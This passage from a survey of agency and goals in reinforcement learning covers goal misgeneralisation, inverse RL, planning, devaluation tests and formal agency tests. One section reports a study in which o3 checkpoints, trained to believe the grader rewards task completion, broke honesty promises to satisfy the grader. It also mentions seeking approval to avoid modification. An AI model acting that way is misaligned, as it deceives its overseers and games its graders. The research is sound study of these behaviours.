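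*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training allows this. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in all but a fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops once a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average score, then training can't rule out this policy when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training kept producing mice that went to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of mazes. In a variant where the cheese usually sat on a dish, moving it off the dish in about 1% of mazes was enough to stop mice from going to the dish instead.

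Their remedy is to train more on levels where the policy has high *regret*, which is the gap between its return and the best return possible in that level. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, so it gets more practice in those. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation. Their best practical version worked even when the cheese was away from the corner in only one training level in 100,000, but it relied on a program that solved each maze to find the best possible return. With estimated returns, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The method also assumes that the reward is right in the rare levels. What a network learns to pursue therefore depends on the situations it trains on as well as on the reward function.

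### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The CoinRun results depend on an inference from what the character did to what it was pursuing. *Inverse RL* formalises this kind of inference by searching for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. But a constant reward function can explain any behaviour, so we learn nothing about a system's goal from finding that it fits. If a system receives the same reward at every step forever, every policy has the same return, so every policy is optimal. (If some actions can end the episode early, the constant has to be 0.)

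Langosco and colleagues describe two kinds of ambiguity that earlier work on inverse RL had identified. In the first, the reward functions differ only in form, as when one is double the other, so no observation could distinguish them and none needs to. In the second, the same behaviour is optimal under both reward functions in every situation observed so far, but different behaviour would be optimal elsewhere. Rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the right-hand wall were ambiguous in this second way until the coin was moved.

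To choose among reward functions, inverse RL has to add assumptions. One is a *prior*, a judgment of how plausible each reward function is before seeing any behaviour. Another is a model of how a system with a given reward function would behave. If $\tau$ is the observed sequence of states and actions, then

$$P(R \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid R)\,P(R)$$

A popular model makes the probability of a sequence proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is the sequence's total reward. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two paths and, under one hypothesis, the path with a coin is worth 3 and the other path 0. The system should then take the coin path about 95% of the time, compared with 50% under a constant reward. Taking the coin path ten times in a row is about 630 times as probable under the coin hypothesis as under a constant reward.

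But this result depends heavily on the behaviour model. If we assumed instead that the system tends to choose whatever is worst for its goal, the same ten choices would show that it was trying to avoid coins. The observed choices alone don't refute this assumption, though it is a silly one to make about most systems. Someone who thinks a system has no goals can also reject the whole set of hypotheses. And a system's preferences may violate the conditions for the reward hypothesis. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* warns that a reward function may not adequately capture such preferences.

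### Systems that know about their graders

Turner's argument is weaker for language models. The robot in his example had no concept of reward when its training began, so training had no thoughts about reward to strengthen. A language model has usually been trained on text about reward, RL and automated grading before its RL training starts. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022.

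It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether RL has had this effect. As long as the grader (the process that scores a model's outputs) rewards what the developers intended, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two by changing what models believe. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents with these preferences swapped. They used training rather than stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

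Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. When the copies came from a version late in the run, the one that had learned that the grader rewards task completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Over the run, the models became more likely on average to side with the grader, while their responses to disagreements between users and developers changed comparatively little.

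This is fairly direct evidence that RL can lead a system to act on its beliefs about what earns reward. The late copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty usually gave up completing the task, and Turner defines a reward optimizer by a similar choice. But a reward optimizer has to make that choice reliably, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary between kinds of situations. They also say that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Either way, the late version was much more sensitive to the grader than the CoinRun policy was to the coin.

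### Reward as evidence

Many neuroscientists use RL to model people and animals, which raises the question of what in them corresponds to reward. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at the UMass Amherst symposium, De Font-Reaulx (2026) points out that reward in standard RL is both the signal used to update value estimates and the quantity the agent tries to maximise. It is hard to find anything in people that serves as both.

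One option is to identify reward with the innate signals that food, sex and injury trigger. These are simple enough to drive learning. But on this view, science and love would be worth pursuing only as ways to get more of those signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. Another option is to identify reward with achieving what people want for its own sake, such as proving a famous conjecture or seeing their children flourish. But people seem to learn many of these goals, and if learning needs a target, defenders of this view have to explain what the target was before people had the goals.

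De Font-Reaulx proposes that the mind represents and tries to maximise a quantity called "basic value", and that reward signals are evidence about this quantity. A signal from the retina helps the brain estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the signal. In the same way, a pleasant taste updates an estimate of how good the food is. People can also revise such an estimate by reasoning, as when someone who wants a doughnut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. A reward signal produced by pressing a button would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion.

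In the formal version, a hidden parameter $\theta^*$ fixes the basic value $u_{\theta^*}(s,a,s')$ of going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. The agent never observes $\theta^*$. It receives a signal $o$ and can treat it as the reward in the usual temporal difference update. For a system that keeps its estimates in a table, these still converge on the right values if the signal is correct on average:

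$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid s,a,s'\,] = u_{\theta^*}(s,a,s')$$

If healthy eating has basic value but the reward signal responds to sugar, the signal does not reliably track basic value, and the agent's value estimates can stay wrong however much it eats. Standard RL is the special case in which the signal and basic value are the same.

Turner and de Font-Reaulx both deny that the reward signal has to be the goal. Turner thinks that people come to care about many things, such as dogs and friends, whereas de Font-Reaulx thinks that every motivation aims at tracking the same quantity and that nothing is a terminal goal.

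A weakness of the proposal is that it is unclear what would make a signal misleading. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of it accurate. Someone could optimise for holiness, for example, even if no such property existed. But if nothing makes the estimates accurate, it is hard to say why a strong response to sugar is a mistake about sugar's value rather than just a fact about what that person values.

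Evidentialism is a theory of natural agents, and it doesn't fit DQN well. DQN's training program treats changes in the score as correct by definition, and no one has shown that the network represents anything else for which the score is evidence. If the score counter broke, DQN would learn to maximize the broken counter's output, and nothing in its training would count this as an error.

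## World models and planning: acting for reasons

DQN learns how much reward its actions have brought, but not how they change its environment. Other RL systems learn how their actions change the environment and use this to choose what to do. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) holds that RL systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search forward through a model of their environment are capable of something more, which "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

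### One change, two responses

A *model-free* system like DQN learns which actions pay. A *model-based* system learns, or receives from its designers, a model with two parts: an estimate $\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)$ of how likely each action is to lead to each state, and an estimate $\hat{R}(s,a)$ of the reward. When it has to choose, it works out the value of each option from the model:

$$Q(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

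The two kinds of system can behave identically as long as nothing changes. In the earlier two-step example, action $a_3$ earns 1 and ends the episode, while $a_2$ earns nothing but leads to a state where $a_4$ earns 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a planner and a fully trained Q-learner both value $a_2$ at 9 and take it.

Now suppose the reward for $a_4$ falls from 10 to 0, and an engineer enters the new figure in the planner's model. The planner recalculates $a_2$ as $0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$, compares it with 1 for $a_3$, and takes $a_3$ at once. The Q-learner has to find out by playing. With the same step size as before (0.5), its estimates at the end of each pass are:

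| Pass after the change | Estimate for $a_4$ | Estimate for $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 2.81 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

The first pass does not change the estimate for $a_2$ because the system updates it before $a_4$ fails to yield a reward. Exploration aside, the system takes $a_2$ six more times and switches to $a_3$ only on the seventh pass.

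This comparison is a little unfair, since only the planner received the new information. But giving the Q-learner the same information doesn't fix the problem. If the engineer sets its estimate for $a_4$ to 0 by hand, the estimate for $a_2$ is still 9, and it falls only as the system keeps taking $a_2$, to 4.5, 2.25, 1.13 and then 0.56 over four more wasted passes. The Q-learner has no record that $a_2$ leads to the place where $a_4$ is available, so it can't work out that $a_2$ is now worth less without taking $a_2$ again.

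### Rats and levers

Psychologists use almost the same test on animals. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual design. Rodents learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the food undesirable to half of them, by letting them eat their fill of it or by conditioning an aversion to it, and treat the other half the same way with a different food. Finally, all the animals get access to the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers anything, so they can't learn during the test that pressing brings a food they now dislike. An animal that presses less has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is no longer worth having.

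Rodents press less for the devalued food after moderate training but not after extensive training, a pattern researchers have found many times in animals and people. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* compared how each mouse behaved after 45 minutes of access to the flavour of liquid food it had earned in training and after 45 minutes of access to a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed significantly less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for. They had drunk similar amounts both times, so fullness alone doesn't explain the difference.

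An overtrained rat thus resembles the Q-learner, while a moderately trained one resembles the planner. Haas notes that differences between RL algorithms have helped researchers distinguish habitual, goal-directed and "Pavlovian" control in people and other animals. The Pavlovian system produces unlearned responses such as licking water.

Psychologists often describe goal-directed behaviour in terms that philosophers would recognise. *GOALIATH*, a theory of such behaviour, reports two criteria from Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson. A behaviour is a goal-directed action if the animal shows evidence of knowing how the behaviour relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and of wanting that outcome (the desire criterion). *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* also requires knowledge of what one's actions cause, and adds that internal representations of the desired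 outcome must guide the choice. A planner has $\hat{P}$ in place of the knowledge and $\hat{R}$ in place of the wanting.

If these criteria also identify acting for reasons, the same rat could press the same lever for a reason early in training and out of habit later. Acting for reasons would then depend on how each action is produced, so a creature or program could do it on some occasions and not others.

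### From search to reasons

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is a good test of whether this applies to machines. Its programmers gave it the rules, which are a perfect model of how each move changes the board. By playing against itself, it trained a network that suggests promising moves and estimates who is likely to win from a given position. It chooses each move using Monte Carlo tree search. It follows promising moves in simulation until it reaches a position it hasn't yet examined, evaluates that position with the network, adjusts the estimates for the moves that led there, and starts again from the current position. After many simulations, it plays the move it explored most.

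Suppose AlphaZero can capture a queen, but doing so would let its opponent force checkmate two moves later. The network may rate the capture highly, since winning a queen usually wins the game. When the search follows the opponent's replies, it reaches the checkmate. The estimate for the capture then drops sharply, and AlphaZero plays a different move.

One can then argue that it acts for reasons as follows:

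1. AlphaZero has internal states that stand for the positions its moves would lead to.
2. It has other states that stand for how good those positions are.
3. It plays a move because of how these states combine, and a change in either kind would change the move accordingly.
4. To act for a reason is to act because of how one represents the situation and the value of the outcome.
5. So AlphaZero acts for reasons.

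DQN falls short at the third step. Its estimates reflect the value of outcomes, but in its standard design they don't represent the outcomes separately from their value, so one can't change the outcomes without retraining the value estimates. The instrumental view of agency that Butlin set out in 2022 also requires learning, so it excludes a planner that has learned nothing. AlphaZero meets this requirement because it learned its evaluations. MuZero, a related program, also learned its model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives MuZero as an example of planning in the usual engineering sense.

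The fourth step is the controversial one. Davidson's early view requires a belief and a desire, and someone could accept that representations guide AlphaZero's play but deny that they are beliefs or desires. Calling them beliefs and desires doesn't settle whether they are. *Active Inference (2026)* uses these terms for a rival to reward-based RL, in which a system acts to bring about the observations it is set up to expect. The system's estimate of the hidden state of the world counts as its belief. Its desires are the logarithms of probabilities that favour some observations over others, so a system with 0.9 for "warm" and 0.1 for "cold" prefers warmth by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The paper concludes that the architecture itself encodes intentionality, but one could equally call a thermostat's reading a belief and its set point a desire.

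The planner's model would serve a different goal just as well, whereas the thermostat's reading has only one use. If an engineer gave AlphaZero the goal of losing as quickly as possible, it could plan with the same rules, though it would need new evaluations of positions. In people, too, one belief can serve many desires. Believing that the shop closes at six can lead you to hurry if you want milk or to dawdle if you want to avoid the owner. This similarity is a reason to take the comparison with belief seriously, though it won't be enough for a philosopher who thinks that beliefs require language or consciousness.

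Shea's *Representation and Agency* argues that realist accounts of agency should include mechanisms for coherence, and that these become more important as planning becomes more sophisticated. If someone attributes goals to a system from its behaviour, the behaviour must already be fairly coherent, or the attribution would predict nothing. But a realist about representations could find a good goal and a good calculation inside a system that keeps undoing its own work. Shea's example of a coherent agent is a person at a buffet who wants both food and his friends' good opinion, and who trades one off against the other in a fairly stable way.

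RL provides one mechanism for weighing goals against each other, because a single total return determines how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. This is especially simple for AlphaZero, whose only objective is to win. A household robot with separate planners for warming and airing a room, and with no shared return, could repeatedly open and close the same window even if each planner searched flawlessly.

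### Planning that nobody built in

The contrast between planners and model-free systems is less clear in large networks. A system is called "model-free" because engineers didn't build a model into it, but it may learn one during training.

Bush and colleagues looked for planning inside a model-free network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. Careless pushes can make a level impossible to finish, so looking ahead helps. The network has three layers and runs its internal computation three times before each move, but it has no component for predicting the next state. Similar networks had beaten MuZero at Sokoban, and they solved more levels when researchers gave them extra computing time. These results suggested planning, but they could also have come from many good rules of thumb.

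To tell the difference, Bush and colleagues required evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They first trained simple classifiers, called *linear probes*, to predict two things from the network's activity at each square: the direction, if any, from which the character would next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the character would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it could do little to solve the puzzle by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Combined, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

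The routes also changed in ways that resemble a search. Several grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network seemed to form a short route, then replace it with a longer one when the short one turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the character stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes inside the network became better predictors of its later actions.

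The researchers then altered the plans. They made levels with a short path and a long path, where the character normally took the short one. They added a signal for "never" to the squares on the short path and a direction signal to the first square of the long path. The character then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer altered, compared with 28% to 34% for random signals of similar strength. Redirecting a box in the same way worked in 56%, 73% and 81% of cases in the three layers, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random signals. The character had to find most of the long path without further directions, which is hard to explain if the signals simply controlled its movements directly.

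This is good evidence that the network has plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples in which the network replaces a bad route with a better one. The experiments also changed how the character solved a level without changing its goal. If putting a box on a particular target became worthless, a planner like MuZero could change its reward estimate and replan. The Sokoban network has no obvious place to make that change, so it might plan its routes as AlphaZero does and still fail a devaluation test, as DQN would.

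Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban rewards planning unusually well, and repeated internal computation is well suited to planning. Still, we can no longer assume that a system labeled "model-free" doesn't plan.

### What competent agents must know

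The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested in 1991 that an intelligent machine could do without internal models because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit to this idea. If a system is competent at a wide enough range of goals that take several steps, an observer can reconstruct how its environment works by giving it different goals and watching what it does.

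The theorem concerns a finite environment whose rules don't change, in which every state is reachable from every other and at least two actions are available. The system sees the whole state, doesn't act at random, and accepts a goal as part of its input. Goals can be sequences, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or choices between sequences. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The system must succeed at every goal up to depth $n$ at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible policy would. For any $n$ above 1, its choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$ with

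$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a robot's lever opens a door 70% of the time. At depth 101 and with $\delta = 0.1$, the error in estimating that probability from the robot's behavior is at most about 0.068. Behavior on long goals is informative even when the system usually fails at them. For a much worse robot with $\delta = 0.9$, the maximum error is slightly lower, about 0.065, if its goals go down to depth 1,001.

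In the proof, the robot makes a kind of bet on ten pulls of the lever. Its first action commits it to getting either at most $r$ successes or more than $r$. If the lever works 70% of the time, a perfect robot bets on "more than 6" when $r$ is 6, which has a 65% chance, and on "at most 7" when $r$ is 7, which has a 62% chance. Someone who sees it switch between these two values of $r$ can infer that the lever works between about 64% and 74% of the time. More pulls narrow the range.

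The researchers also tried a simplified version of the procedure on systems trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each system failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank as the systems mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to systems that act partly at random or see only part of the state. For systems that act partly at random, this version requires $\delta$ to be below one half.

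The theorem doesn't apply to DQN, which pursues one goal per game, or to the Q-learner in the two-step example. The Q-learner's estimate of 9 for $a_2$ would be the same if $a_2$ gave a reward of 9 and ended the episode, so nobody could tell from this number what $a_2$ leads to. Richens and colleagues also prove that a system whose goals concern only the next state may provide no information about the transition probabilities, however well it performs.

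The theorem's implications for acting for reasons are less clear. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows the policy contains a world model, but not that the system uses the model to plan. The theorem covers any system with the right behaviour, including an impossibly large table that lists the correct action for every history and goal. Such a table would contain a world model in the sense that tree rings contain a record of past weather, which a scientist can read but the tree does not use.

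The table would still do well in a devaluation test. Given a new goal, it would take the right action at once, as the planner does. An instrumentalist would probably credit it with beliefs about the environment, because it behaves as if it had them. A realist would want to know how it produced the action, and in this case there is nothing to find except a long list. The theorem is therefore better evidence for beliefs on the instrumentalist's view than on the realist's. (It also recovers the true environment, whereas beliefs can be false. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers a system's own, possibly mistaken model, but it assumes from the start that the system has one and acts on it fairly well.)

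### Intentions that last

People can decide on Monday what to do on Friday, and they usually stick to the decision. The philosopher Michael Bratman built an influential theory of agency around this. In his account, someone who forms an intention stops deliberating about whether to do something and turns to how to do it. Someone who has decided to visit Utrecht, for example, stops considering whether to go and starts looking at trains. Two papers for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology disagree about whether RL fits this account, and about which of the two should be revised if it doesn't.

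*Plans, Planning, and Intention* favors RL's account of planning. It defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. As evidence that people do this, it cites experiments in which an initial choice affects which options are likely to come up later. People's first choices reflect the later rewards and the chances of reaching them, as they would if people simulated both steps. On this definition, planning is a way of deliberating, so an intention can't end deliberation before planning starts. People also don't settle the end before they consider the means, because the value of getting a drink depends partly on what it takes to get one. A simulation can include details as fine as the angle of the arm reaching for the glass.

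Part of this dispute is about the word "planning". Bratman can agree that people simulate outcomes before deciding to go to Utrecht, while using "planning" to mean the arrangements they make afterwards. But he also holds that people tend not to reconsider the decision once they have made it, which is a claim about behavior rather than terminology.

*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency (2026)* argues that RL models can't explain this resistance. Its example is someone who has to do a burdensome task before Friday. She could put it off on any day from Monday to Thursday, but the risk that something will get in the way keeps rising. Psychological studies suggest that people can plan to do such a task early in the week and then carry out the plan. In the RL models the paper criticises, every decision is about what to do now and memory only supplies information about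 the world, so if the person's estimates on Monday favour waiting, she waits.

The paper considers three replies. The first is that if she acted on Monday, acting must have been worth more to her than waiting. This removes the temptation instead of explaining how she resisted it. The second is that she calculates the growing risk and adopts a higher-level policy of acting early. The third is that she rehearses the early action in her mind and builds a "successor representation", which records the states that tend to follow from a given state, so that she can treat the whole sequence as one unit. The paper finds all three inadequate and suggests that she needs another kind of memory that retains a commitment and protects it from passing moods.

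This seems to be a stronger objection to those models than to RL in general. A designer can put "has decided to do it on Monday" into the state and reward the system for following through, much as Alice could reward Bob for keeping to one direction once the state included his last move. RL researchers also use "options", which are courses of action that run until some stopping condition is met. Choosing that condition is harder. A person should drop her plan for Monday if she learns that the job is no longer necessary, but not because she would rather watch television. A system could perhaps learn this distinction from experience, since people who abandon their plans too easily tend to do badly by their own standards. But someone would still have to show that a system does learn it, and that people's intentions work the same way.

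AlphaZero plays without lasting intentions. It searches again before every move and drops a promising attack as soon as it finds something better. It doesn't get tired or tempted, so it loses little by reconsidering. For Bratman, an intention is more than a belief and a desire, so AlphaZero could act for reasons in Davidson's early sense and still lack the kind of agency that lets a person keep a resolution.

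### Whether modelling is the essence of agency

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, gives prediction a larger role than Butlin does. Members of a functional kind, such as clocks, share what they do rather than what they are made of. Davoody Beni proposes that something is an agent because it can make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, and that this ability explains its other features. Such models represent what would happen if the agent took various actions, including ones it never takes. The definition draws on computational neuroscience and is meant to cover artificial agents as well as natural ones.

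For the systems above, this definition gives nearly the opposite results to Butlin's instrumental view. A planner whose programmer supplied the whole model has learned nothing, but it has the essential property because it can work out what each option would lead to. The Q-learner has learned from consequences but seems to lack the property. It estimates only how much reward an action it doesn't take would bring, not what would happen, though one could call this estimate a counterfactual of a sort.

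The proposal explains well why planners adapt quickly and why we find it natural to give reasons for what they do. It is harder to defend as an account of all agency. A bacterium that swims towards food probably doesn't represent what would happen if it swam the other way, and anyone who counts it as an agent will think Davoody Beni has found the essence of something narrower than agency. Overtrained rats are a less serious problem, because a rat that presses a lever from habit may still be able to model outcomes on other occasions.

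Butlin assumes that agency comes in several forms, so he doesn't have to choose a single essence. A Q-learner can be a minimal agent without acting for reasons, while a system that has learned to plan can be a minimal agent and also act for reasons. Finding out which description fits the Sokoban network requires looking at its internal workings, and Bush and colleagues' experiments place it somewhere between the two. It seems to choose routes based on where they lead, but nobody has shown that it could abandon the goal of getting the boxes onto the targets.

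## Tests that detect or measure agency

Bush and colleagues had to build probes and redesign levels specifically for one Sokoban network to find out whether it plans. Other researchers have looked for general procedures that use a record or a causal model of a system to detect or measure its agency. Several of these start from Dennett's account of how people predict things. With the *physical stance*, we predict where a stone will land from its speed and the laws of motion. With the *intentional stance*, we treat something as a rational agent and predict that it will do what it should do given its beliefs and desires. Instrumentalists like Dennett justify the intentional stance by its success in prediction, so a formal test has to specify how much the stance must improve predictions, and compared with what.

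### A goal or a rule?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two explanations of the same behaviour. In one, the system is a "device" that follows a rule linking inputs to outputs. In the other, it is an "agent" that does what best serves some goal. The test takes in a sequence of observations and actions and treats the two explanations as equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule then gives

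$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goals on the tester's list, and $M_d$ is the same average over device rules.

They tried this on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right. Each balloon is a possible goal, and for each goal a program works out the best move from every square. An agent may make mistakes at any constant rate, and the formula averages over all the rates. If there is always exactly one best move, and the triangle makes it on $k$ of $T$ steps, the goal gives the observed moves a probability of

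$$\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{k}^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{T-k}$$

A device reacts only to its *context*, which consists of its last move and whatever is in the next cell in that direction. If a context comes up $n$ times and the triangle responds with the four moves $n_1, n_2, n_3$ and $n_4$ times, device rules give those responses an average probability of

$$\frac{3!\;n_1!\,n_2!\,n_3!\,n_4!}{(n+3)!}$$

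and multiplying the results for all the contexts gives $M_d$.

Suppose the triangle moves right ten times across open floor, straight towards the red balloon. Each move is the best one for reaching that balloon and wrong for the other three goals. The path has a probability of 1/11 under the red goal and almost zero under the others, so the average over the four goals is about 1/44. The triangle responds the same way to the same context at every step, so the device probability is $3! \times 10!/13! = 1/286$. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 0.87.

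Now suppose it takes a winding path on which every goal recommends five of the ten moves, and five contexts come up twice each, with the same response both times. Under each goal, the probability of this path is $1/(11 \times 252 \times 243)$, or about 1.5 in a million. Under the device rules, each context contributes a factor of 1/10, so the probability is 1 in 100,000. The probability that it is an agent is then about 0.13.

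The gridworld results mostly match what an onlooker would probably conclude. The numbers below are negative logarithms of $M_d$ and $M_g$, so the lower number indicates the better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
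| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The slow route still counts as an agent's because that balloon was hard to reach, and a device would have been unlikely to reach it. The fifth result depended on including agents that can change goals. With only fixed goals, the agent score was 92.1 and the device explanation scored better. In the last case, the test gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, but neither explanation fits well, since a model that gave each move a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6 and beat both. The test assumes that everything is either an agent or a device of the listed kinds, so it can only show which explanation is less bad.

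The result also depends on how many goals the tester considers. If the grid had 40 balloons and the straight path still suited only one, $M_g$ would fall to about 1/440, and the probability that the triangle is an agent would fall from 0.87 to 0.39, even though the triangle behaved the same way. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

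A tester could try to avoid handpicked lists by including every computable rule and giving shorter ones more weight. But some of those rules consist of a planning program plus a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device, with a description that is longer only by the fixed length of the planner. This would limit how strong the evidence for agency could be. Penalising slow programs reduces this problem, but the penalty doesn't apply to agents' planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. This seems reasonable, but it means the tester is partly adjusting the test to give sensible answers.

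A system can pass this test without planning or learning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which plays well even without search. The network is purely reactive, but describing it as a device would take a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A frozen policy can therefore count as an agent. So can the network that learned to copy DQN's moves by supervised learning, which Butlin does not count as an agent. It gets the same probability as DQN because the test depends only on behaviour.

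### Every system has a goal that fits

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a result that is a problem for tests of this kind. They describe a system's supposed mental state using an environment it "believes" it is in and an event that counts as success. Relative to that description, the system is ideally rational if it makes success as likely as possible. They show that for any behaviour without randomness, there is an environment in which that behaviour is the only optimal one. In the environment used in the proof, any departure from what the system actually does makes success permanently impossible. This resembles the reward function that rewards a program for pushing left, except that here the beliefs as well as the goal are chosen to fit the behaviour.

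So showing that a system acts optimally for some goal can't distinguish agents from anything else. McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge for Orseau and colleagues' approach. The obvious reply is that a goal constructed to fit the system's behavior has to list every move the system makes, so it is no simpler than the device rule and offers no predictive advantage. This reply seems right, but it depends entirely on how the tester measures simplicity. McGregor and colleagues agree that attributing such goals is rarely useful, and they list as a limitation that their framework has no way to rank these attributions.

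They also show how hard it is to infer beliefs from behaviour. Suppose a system's first step usually achieves its goal, but the system can't tell whether it has. Its second step matters only if the first one failed, and then only action B will help. It should therefore always choose B, even if there is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded. Someone who watched only the second step could conclude that the system was certain it had failed, when it was ignoring the case in which its choice made no difference.

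*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) formalizes the intentional stance differently. It checks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with having beliefs about hidden facts and acting optimally on them, rather than comparing predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of a task in which a system doesn't see the whole state. The test uses the system's internal states as well as its outputs, and it doesn't need a rival device explanation. But the tester has to supply the task, so a positive result shows only that the system can be interpreted as solving that task.

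### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to Orseau and colleagues' test. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is too short for a goal to compress. Also, judging a system only by what it actually does can lead us to mistake luck for agency. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. Their own test therefore depends on what a system would do if its actions had different effects.

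The smallest example has a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy, so the mouse's position ($X$) matches its choice only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse gets a utility ($U$) of 1 if it finds the cheese. Choosing right succeeds with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, compared with 0.3 for left.

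An ordinary causal graph would contain only the bottom row of the diagram below. Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" for each variable, which determines how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for $D$ is the mouse's decision rule, the one for $X$ is how slippery the ice is, and the one for $U$ is where the cheese tends to be.

```
  +------------------------+
  |  +---------+           |
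  v  v         |           |
 D-rule      X-rule      U-rule
   |           |           |
   v           v           v
   D --------> X --------> U
```

The mouse is an agent because of the two arrows into the D-rule. To find them, an experimenter changes one mechanism, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether another mechanism changes in response. If the cheese is moved to the left 90% of the time and the mouse can learn this, the mouse starts choosing left. It also starts choosing left if the ice usually sends it the wrong way. The changes have to be large enough to alter the mouse's best choice. If the cheese were on the right only 60% of the time, the mouse would still have no reason to switch.

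A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter makes whether the mouse gets cheese independent of its position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. It still responds to changes in $U$ itself, as long as its choice can affect $U$. The procedure therefore labels $D$ a decision and $U$ a utility. Its output is a diagram showing which variables are an agent's decisions and which are its goals. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change, which a slow or clumsy learner wouldn't do.

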